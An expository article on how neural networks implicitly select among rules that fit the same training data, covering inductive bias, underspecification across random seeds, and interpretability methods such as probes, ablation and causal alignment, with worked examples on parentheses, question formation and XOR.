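# Which hypothesis has a neural network learned? Implicit and explicit selection, and why the answer cannot be read from the weights

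## How a learner settles on a rule, with and without writing it down

A machine learning program receives inputs paired with correct outputs and produces a rule for further inputs. A *hypothesis* is a rule of this kind that assigns an output to every possible input, including those absent from the training data. Many hypotheses usually fit the same examples, and a learning method can arrive at one in two ways. In *explicit selection*, the method chooses among written hypotheses, such as formulas or short programs, so a person can inspect the one chosen. In *implicit selection*, the method adjusts numbers until the outputs on the examples are correct, which produces a hypothesis without anyone writing one down.

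Neural networks select a rule implicitly. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The units' outputs on a particular input are the network's *activations*. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that lower the error on the examples, a procedure called gradient descent. Training produces a file of weights, sometimes billions of them, with no statement of the rule they implement. It is often unclear whether anyone can work out that rule afterwards, and how far to trust the network if nobody can.

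### Eight rules that fit five rows

The smallest useful example has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. That makes 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and since a hypothesis picks 0 or 1 for each of them, there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. Chan (2020), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, gives the correct output for six of the eight inputs and shows that four hypotheses still fit. Take away one more output and eight fit, because each of the three open rows can go either way. Researchers call the set of hypotheses that still fit the *version space*. Here are the five labelled rows, with three of the eight survivors:

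| a b c | Training label | Exactly one 1 | Odd number of 1s | a is 1, or b and c differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An explicit learner can list all eight and choose by a stated criterion, such as the shortest formula. But length depends on the language. If the language has two operations, "and" and "exclusive or" (XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), the shortest formula that fits is a XOR b XOR c, the odd-number rule. If it instead has "and", "or" and "not", and length means the number of times a variable occurs, two formulas tie for shortest at five occurrences: "(a or b or c) and not (b and c)", and "a or ((b or c) and not (b and c))". Both output 1 on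 101 and on 110, where the odd-number rule outputs 0. The result therefore depends on a decision somebody made before any data arrived. But that decision and the winning formula are both written down, so a critic can object to either. Program search, in which a computer tests candidate programs against examples, works the same way on a larger scale.

A network fitted to the same five rows also produces outputs on the other three, without naming a function. In a hand-built example, the network has three hidden units, which switch from 0 to 1 when at least one, at least two, and all three of the inputs are 1, respectively. The output is a weighted sum of these units and counts as 1 if it exceeds one half. Gradient descent adjusts only the three output weights. Training on the five rows moves the "at least one" weight to 1 and the "at least two" weight to −1. The "all three" unit is off on every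 training row, so its weight doesn't affect the error and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. The network follows the odd-number rule if that value is above one half and the exactly-one rule if it is below, with a perfect training score either way.

The design of this small network also narrows the choice of rule before training begins. Its hidden units respond only to the number of 1s in the input, so 101 and 110 must get the same output as 011. The network therefore cannot learn six of the eight remaining rules.

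### Why the examples cannot settle it

On each of the three open rows, four of the eight survivors output 1 and four output 0, so a learner that treats all survivors alike has no reason to choose either output. To choose, it needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. A preference for short formulas is one example. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner without one cannot go beyond memorising its examples, as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report on the need for biases in learning.

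The no-free-lunch theorem quantifies this. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version that assumes every possible labelling of the inputs is equally probable. Any algorithm, on any training data, then has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on unseen inputs, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels, that is one half, the same as tossing a coin. The assumption is the weak point, because it describes a world where the training data carry no evidence about unseen inputs and there is therefore nothing to learn.

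*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems are unlike most of those the theorem averages over. The argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all long sequences have nearly the maximum complexity, so no program much shorter than such a sequence can produce it. The problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and when data has low complexity, a preference for simple labelings is enough to learn from it. The theorem still holds, but nobody will ever pose most of the problems it covers.

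Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, makes the preference for simplicity explicit. Each candidate program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If the odd-number rule took a ten-bit program and the exactly-one rule a thirteen-bit program, the odd-number rule would start with eight times the weight. Programs that get any training row wrong are then eliminated, and the prediction for a new row is a weighted vote among the rest. No computer can carry this out in full, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever finish running. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, which can shift program lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. That constant matters little for a large dataset but can matter a lot for eight rows. The scheme is still useful as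 a standard of comparison, because its preference is fully specified before it sees any data.

### Where a network's preference comes from

A neural network is also more likely to learn some functions than others, and researchers have to measure this bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using a larger version of the same puzzle with seven binary inputs. That gives 128 rows and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, roughly 3 × 10³⁸. They trained networks on 64 of the rows, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, about 2 × 10¹⁹. A learner that picks one of those at random does no better than chance on the other 64 rows. The networks did far better than chance whenever the target function was simple.

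To find out why, the researchers drew random weights 100 million times and, without training the networks, recorded which function each one computed. They estimated a function's complexity, K, from how well a compression method shortens its column of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2 to the power of −K. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2 to the power of K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network computes functions of every level of complexity about equally often. A function picked at random from the full list, by contrast, is almost certain to be complicated.

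With one common choice of unit, a wider spread in the initial random weights can upset this balance by weakening the preference for simplicity. At the widest setting, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions, so errors on simple targets rose. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets, and by the no-free-lunch theorem, neither beats random choice when averaged over all possible targets.

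In the same experiment, networks started from 1,000 different sets of initial weights reached many different functions, all of which fit the 64 training rows perfectly. The most common function was usually simpler than the true one when the networks had a strong preference for simplicity, and usually more complex when that preference was weak. Implicit selection of this kind favours simple functions whether or not they are right.

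Architecture and initialisation account for most of the preference in this setting. Gradient descent reached functions with about the same frequencies as randomly sampling weights and keeping those that fit the data, so the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) added little. It is uncertain how far this result applies to large models. Similar trends appeared on two standard sets of small images, but Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

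Regularisation and data order also affect which rule a network learns. *Regularisation* is any pressure that training applies besides fitting the examples. One form, weight decay, pulls all weights towards zero. In the hand-built network above, mild weight decay would shrink the idle third weight and so select the exactly-one rule. Another form, dropout, switches off random units at each step. Data order matters because later examples adjust weights that earlier examples have already moved.

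Preferring a simple rule can also be a mistake. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which took evolution millions of years, and have puzzled engineers for decades, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple rule that seems to solve one, even on held-out examples, probably relies on a superficial feature of the data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of an image classifier that may label every orange object a basketball if the only orange objects in its dataset are basketballs. "Orange" is a simpler rule than "basketball", and it fits that dataset equally well.

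### Equal scores, different rules

Statisticians had met this problem before modern neural networks existed. In a paper on two cultures of statistical modelling, Leo Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear formula that uses five. Of the roughly 140,000 possible subsets, many usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman sketched three such formulas, two of which share a single variable while the third shares none with either. An analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. Breiman also reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time. The runs ended at 32 distinct minima, all with about the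 same test error.

Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the data therefore cannot single out the model that generated them. The Rashomon effect applies to written formulas as much as to networks. An analyst can compare three regression formulas and see that they disagree, but cannot tell by looking at two weight files whether the networks agree.

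*Underspecification* is now the standard term in machine learning for when several different hypotheses are consistent with the training data and test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term. Developers normally hold back some examples at random and score the finished model on them. A good score justifies expecting good average performance on further *in-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs like those in training, but not on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ systematically from the training inputs.

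D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. If that were the only cause, identical training runs would produce models with identical defects. So they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. When the images were changed in brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Scores on the standard test were at best a weak predictor of how well each network would handle a given corruption.

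On the ordinary test images, any two of these networks disagreed about 16% of the time. Their scores were nearly identical, but they made different mistakes, so they were following different rules even on familiar inputs. On photographs with unusual settings and viewpoints, they disagreed 51% of the time.

Later work reproduces the pattern in language and speech models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech recogniser that all began from the same weights. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of voices. The run with the best score on the familiar recordings had the worst on the other collection. Because the starting weights were the same, the seed could affect only data order and dropout. The paper does not attribute the differences to data order alone,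 because the hardware may also have added numbers in a different sequence from run to run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) held data order fixed and varied only the initial weights of language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Benchmark scores still varied a great deal, though a few measures were fairly stable. Both experiments show that choices nobody makes on purpose can change a model's behaviour, and that the usual score may not reveal the change, but neither identifies the rules the models had learned.

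*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, and that two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation may then be true of the model that training happened to produce but not of another that performs equally well. The researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that builds a language model designed to be interpretable, so the claim favors their product. "Arbitrarily" is also stronger than the seed experiments justify, since a spread in scores on new inputs is only weak evidence about mechanisms.

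### Three questions about one network

"What has the network learned?" can mean several things, and answers to one version often get passed off as answers to another.

Asking which hypothesis a network has learned can mean asking which rule it follows on new inputs. In this sense, the rule depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every possible input follow the same rule, even if they compute it differently.

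The question can also be about which algorithm computes that rule. A program for the odd-number rule could add up the inputs and check whether the total is odd, start at 0 and flip its answer at each 1, or look up the answer in an eight-row table. No test of outputs can tell these programs apart. The distinction matters in practice for language models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small language models handle ambiguous words, found signs that one capability may depend on different mechanisms in different models, even when the models have the same architecture and see the same training text in the same order.

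Asking which hypothesis a network has learned can also mean asking whether anyone can state the rule in a form a person can use. An exact description of the algorithm may not help. The full list of a network's multiplications and additions describes exactly how it computes its output, but nobody can use it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses *simulatability* for the strict standard that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. By that standard, a huge decision tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network. Writing a hypothesis down lets people inspect it, but some written hypotheses are still too long to be useful.

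In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish between not knowing what patterns a network has encoded and not knowing how training produced them. They attribute the second kind of ignorance to features of training that nobody can remove without changing how networks learn, including its sensitivity to the initial weights.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, a degree of access that few sciences have. In their view, the obstacle to understanding networks is complexity rather than a lack of access. They are optimistic that a theory will emerge that describes broad statistics of training and performance. Such a theory could succeed on its own terms without identifying the rule a particular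 network has learned.

The weights fully determine the rule. With three binary inputs, anyone can run the network on all eight combinations and write down the table. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, around 10²³⁶, so a tester can only sample them, and the results leave the rule underspecified on the rest. The weights also give every arithmetic step of the algorithm, but they do not mark which groups of steps form a meaningful operation. Different weight files can implement the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the numbers in the file without changing any output. A layer of 40 units, the width that Mingard and colleagues used, has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ such orderings. A usable statement of the rule also has to be short and in terms a person already understands, which no list of numbers provides.

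How much this matters depends on what one wants from the network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observes that if trust means confidence in average accuracy on familiar inputs, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Someone who plans to hand over control to the model will also want to know which cases it gets wrong, and whether a human would have got them right. Answering those questions requires at least some knowledge of the rule.

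### Tools for looking inside

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. A few tools recur throughout the field.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the number of 1s in the input, the activations contain that information. But Madsen and colleagues note that the network may ignore a quantity even when a probe predicts it perfectly, and that probes have succeeded even on randomised activations.

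*Ablation* tests whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher disables the part, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and checks how the output changes. In the hand-built network above, disabling the "all three" unit changes nothing on the five training rows, and it changes the output on 111 only if the network was following the odd-number rule. However, disabling a part may put the network in a state that never arose in training, so its behaviour may reflect the damage more than the part's normal role.

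Researchers call part of a network a *circuit* when they think it carries out a given behaviour. Ablation gives some evidence for this if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and fails when the circuit itself is switched off.

*Causal alignment* is a stricter test that checks a whole proposed algorithm. Suppose the claim is that a network first computes a XOR b and then combines the result with c. The researcher finds the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate result, copies them from a run in which it was 1 into a run in which it was 0, and makes the same change in the written algorithm. If the two outputs agree over many such swaps, the algorithm and the network are causally aligned. This is evidence of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes. The test alone does not rule out that another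 algorithm would also pass.

A *sparse autoencoder* helps when nobody knows what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single features will correspond to things people recognise, and they have found some that do, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But Madsen and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which autoencoders with different random seeds produced different sets of features from the same network, and in which random versions matched fully trained ones on some standard measures. These results lack *identifiability*, the property that the evidence and the chosen criteria leave exactly one explanation, because the sparse autoencoder is itself a learner that settled on one of many solutions that fit.

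## Networks that learned different rules from the same parentheses

Researchers can study rule selection by training many networks on data that fits two known rules, then testing them on inputs where the rules disagree. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of parentheses. They also tried to use each network's activations on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

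### Counting and nesting

Each network reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing parentheses and answers true or false. Let n be the length of the string, and let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing symbols among the first j. The equal-count rule accepts a string when

o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule accepts it when that equation holds and, in addition,

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

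which means that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. The two rules disagree on the string `())(`. It has two symbols of each kind, so the equal-count rule accepts it. But its first three symbols include one opening and two closing parentheses, so the nesting rule rejects it.

Both rules accept half of the 200,000 different training strings and reject the other half. The 1,000 out-of-distribution test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were incorrectly nested. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that applies that rule perfectly gets 100% on the test strings and one that only compares the counts gets 0%.

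The networks were small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. For each of these 18 combinations, the researchers trained one network for every pairing of five sets of starting weights with three data orders, 270 networks in total. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

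### Where the networks landed

Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three of them rejected all, so most of the "nesting" networks only approximate the nesting rule. Li and colleagues found clusters in the networks' answers and concluded that following a rule is a matter of kind, not degree. But in their data, about 130 of the 180 networks with two or three layers accepted between 10% and 90% of the strings.

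A third cluster of 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed neither rule. They accepted test strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis. They could not have relied on the first symbol alone for familiar strings, since that would give the wrong answer on half of the strings that both rules reject.

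Li and colleagues suspect a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that later learning overrides only on familiar strings. Two facts are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Many one-layer networks passed through a stage with the same 55% score, and no network with weight decay ended up in this cluster.

A single rule would also produce the cluster's behaviour on both kinds of string. It accepts a string if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This rule fits the whole training set and is the nesting rule with its second condition checked only at j = 1.

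| String | Kind seen in training | Equal counts | Equal counts and first symbol opens | Proper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| `((()` | yes | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(` | no | accept | accept | reject |
| `))((` | no | accept | reject | reject |

The researchers designed the data around two rules, and the networks learned at least one more. As in the five-row puzzle, the data underspecify the rule, but this problem is too large for anyone to list every rule that fits.

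Depth had a large effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned nesting. Two-layer networks leaned strongly towards it, and only 2% of them leaned towards counting. Three-layer networks varied the most. The number of heads made no significant difference, but changing the random seed for either the starting weights or the data order, with everything else fixed, could move the test score by more than 90 percentage points.

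Counting looks simpler than nesting, since it needs one comparison, while nesting needs one at every position. One-layer networks tended to learn counting, but two-layer networks did not, so "the simplest rule wins" does not predict this pattern. Weight decay, which people often describe as a push towards simplicity, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings. That may be right, but we can't use it to predict which rule a network will learn unless we can measure simplicity for a given architecture beforehand, as Mingard and colleagues did by sampling random weights.

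### Reading the rule from attention

An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that gathers information from other positions in the sequence. In these networks, it gives the current and earlier positions weights that sum to 1, then outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end-of-string marker, where the network gives its answer.

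A position is a *violation* if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. An attention head tracks violations in a string if its attention weights on violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on all other positions. Heads that did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings counted as *hierarchical*.

Almost all of these heads fell into two types. A *violation-detecting* head always puts more weight on violations. A *sign-matching* head does so only when the last position is a violation, and otherwise puts more weight on the positions that obey the nesting rule. Of the networks with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

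These heads were a good sign of nesting. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the test strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

Li and colleagues also predicted which held-out networks were nesting networks. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen other network, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the hierarchical heads scored 0.85, but predictions based only on depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95, so knowing how a network had been trained was more useful than looking inside it. When the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never seen, predictions from the heads were better, scoring 0.73 against 0.54 for the training settings.

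A predictor built from five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position of the weight, scored 0.88 and 0.75 in the two tests, slightly better than the heads in both. These statistics don't measure nesting. The activations therefore carry information about the rule, but one can use it without understanding what the heads do.

The researchers then used an ablation to test whether the networks relied on these patterns, forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all available positions. A network can still check nesting under this constraint. Its first layer can work out at each position whether closings outnumber openings, and its second layer can check whether that ever happened.

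The ablation lowered the nesting score in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads helped carry out the rule. It raised the score in networks with sign-matching heads, so these heads interfered with nesting even though they were more common in nesting networks. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classify heads by familiar strings, as they did for prediction, ablating either type tends to lower the nesting score. One reason is that some heads behave differently on the test strings. Of the heads that tracked violations on familiar strings, 77% also did so on the test strings, while 25% of the sign-matching heads switched to consistently favouring violations. So the clearest case of a head that predicts a rule while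 suppressing it comes from a classification that requires the test strings.

The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed the test scores substantially, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on others. If so, an ablation that has no effect on ordinary data is weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

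A pattern can therefore predict a network's rule without explaining how the network computes it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers but is not thought to cause it. The experiments do not show whether the sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a useful part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

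### The same choice in English questions

Linguists had posed a similar puzzle about children. To turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, which gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A rule that moves the first auxiliary would give "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish these rules, yet they all learn the correct one, so they must have an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure.

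In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen turned the puzzle into a test for neural networks. In the training questions, the first auxiliary was always the main one. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a running state, from 100 random initialisations per design.

Details with no obvious link to grammar changed which rule a network learned. Engineers often treat two common designs, the GRU and the LSTM, as interchangeable. With the same kind of attention, the median GRU chose the main auxiliary 78% of the time and the median LSTM 5%. A GRU keeps the values in its state between −1 and 1. An LSTM's values can grow, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count positions and so perhaps to find the first auxiliary. Capping the LSTM's values raised its figure to 43%, and removing the GRU's cap lowered its figure to 54%. Results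 also varied with the random seed, from 17% to 90% for one design. Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favoured structural rules both in this task and in a second one, on verb tense.

Later results with transformers weakened the case for building tree structure into the network. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Accuracy on the new sentence types kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. On tasks where previous work had reported less than 20% accuracy, longer training raised the average to 80%. Networks of intermediate depth did best, as in the parentheses experiment.

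The networks in these experiments practise copying statements as well as forming questions, and the copied statements can determine which rule they learn for questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied only these statements. When none of them had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 networks failed to learn the structural rule. When all of them had one, most networks learned the rule. Mixtures gave less predictable results. Some runs kept oscillating between the rules, and those that settled ended at 100% or 0% accuracy on the new questions, depending on the seed.

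Simplicity has better support in a verb-agreement task than it had with parentheses. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) wrote structural and word-order grammars for the task and scored each by how simple it was and how well it fitted the data. Transformers tended to generalise structurally when the structural grammar scored higher, but did not in a case where the word-order grammar scored higher. The training objective also mattered. Of five objectives, only predicting every word in the sequence, as language models do, consistently led to structural rules. Even then, one trained network yielded smaller subnetworks that followed different rules, which suggests that a network can contain rules other than the one it mostly follows.

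The variation also occurs outside artificial training sets. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on data similar to their training data. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Some had apparently learned that sentences made of the same words imply each other.

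Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule each of 79 transformers had learned. These networks formed English questions and differed essentially only in seed. The researchers looked for heads that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the structural rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that 53 of all 79 networks did, so guessing "structural" every time would be right for 67% of them. Using the head as the test would be right for 72%, a modest gain. Ablating these heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, so here the attention pattern neither supported nor suppressed the rule it predicted.

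### Predictions from causal mechanisms

A study of a much larger model supports the opposite conclusion. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, would answer a given prompt correctly. They found that the most reliable predictors were activations that played a causal role in producing the answer.

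In one of the five tasks, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had found that the model uses an algorithm that compares the price with each bound and combines the results. It had also located the activations that hold the results of the comparisons. The best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies those activations from a new prompt into runs on older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method treats the mechanism as working on the new prompt and the model's answer as probably right.

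Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such prompt changes. Many other activations predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did after the change, and most of those that did were causal.

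The advantage depended on knowing the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, lower than plain confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions sharing no algorithm beyond the multiple-choice format.

The two studies are compatible because they predict different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks and asked which rule each had learned. Huang and colleagues studied one model and asked on which inputs a known mechanism kept working. Their method can indicate that the mechanism has failed, but it does not identify the rule the model follows instead.

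In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by how similar each category's circuit stayed across different styles of image, and how distinct it was from other categories' circuits. The ranking had a 0.88 correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, against 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activations. They relied on this observed correlation and did not prove that networks with better out-of-distribution accuracy must score higher. The score also does not identify the rule that any network follows.

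### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues defend their approach with *instrumentalism*, the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations, whether or not the things they describe are real. *Realism*, in contrast, holds that successful theories describe real objects and forces. For an instrumentalist, "this network nests" is a good description if it correctly predicts the network's answers, even if no part of the network checks nesting in the way the description suggests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that, under a pragmatic view like this, several conflicting explanations of one network could all be acceptable.

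*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the realist side, holding that trained networks contain explanations and that interpretability researchers work to uncover them. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat prediction as necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a curve fitted to past training runs can predict a property even when no one knows what causes it. Naomi Saphra is an author of both that paper and the parentheses study, so the two papers' positions may be closer than they look.

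The practical objection to instrumentalism is that a correlation can fail when conditions change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should claim only what their evidence supports. A probe can predict when a language model will refuse a request without showing what causes the refusal, and even a successful intervention may not have the same effect on new kinds of prompt. The parentheses experiment partly supports this objection, since the heads' predictive score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on networks with unfamiliar settings. But interventions were no more reliable in that experiment, because their effects on familiar strings did little to predict their effects on new ones.

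Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate attention patterns as failing all three criteria. The parentheses results show that attention patterns can be predictive, at least in a toy setting.

That setting made the job much easier. The researchers knew two candidate rules in advance and could generate any number of strings on which they disagreed. Someone examining a medical classifier or a chatbot usually has no list of candidate rules, and a head that separates two known rules may not help identify a third. The researchers also had 270 networks from which to learn which patterns go with which rule, whereas a company that trains one large model has only that model to study. Li and colleagues add that individual heads matter less in larger models, so a pattern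 that reveals the rule would be harder to find.

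## A network that computes XOR and its thousands of valid explanations

In the parentheses experiments, nobody knew beforehand which rule a network would follow. For XOR with two inputs, a and b, a four-row table gives the complete rule, so the only open question is which algorithm the network uses to compute it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, then counted how many met the standards that interpretability researchers use.

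### Two strategies and a small example

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different answer from the whole network. To interpret a circuit with zero error, the researcher assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit. The assignment is a *consistent mapping* if the researcher can divide each unit's activations into "off" and "on" values so that the unit is on exactly when its gate outputs 1.

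The other strategy starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for the activations that hold its intermediate values. The test is causal alignment, scored by *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An IIA of 1 means they always agree. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that this search cannot discover an algorithm that nobody specified in advance.

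A hand-built network shows how two explanations can both succeed. It has four hidden units:

P = a + b
Q = max(0, a + b − 1)
R = max(0, a − b)
S = max(0, b − a)

The network outputs 1 when P − 2Q + R + S is greater than one half.

| a b | P | Q | R | S | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

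If R and S are switched off, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so P and Q compute XOR by themselves. P is at least 1 when a or b is 1, and Q is 1 only when both are, so the formula is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". If P and Q are switched off instead, the sums are again 0, 1, 1 and 0, but the formula is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Both circuits have zero error and a consistent mapping, but they compute different intermediate values.

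### The counts

In their trained XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The other strategy gave 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. More than one algorithm aligned perfectly with the network, and a single algorithm could align with several different sets of activations.

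The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to about 910,000 in the widest, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. Both counts fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, perhaps because a unit that serves several purposes can be interpreted in fewer ways.

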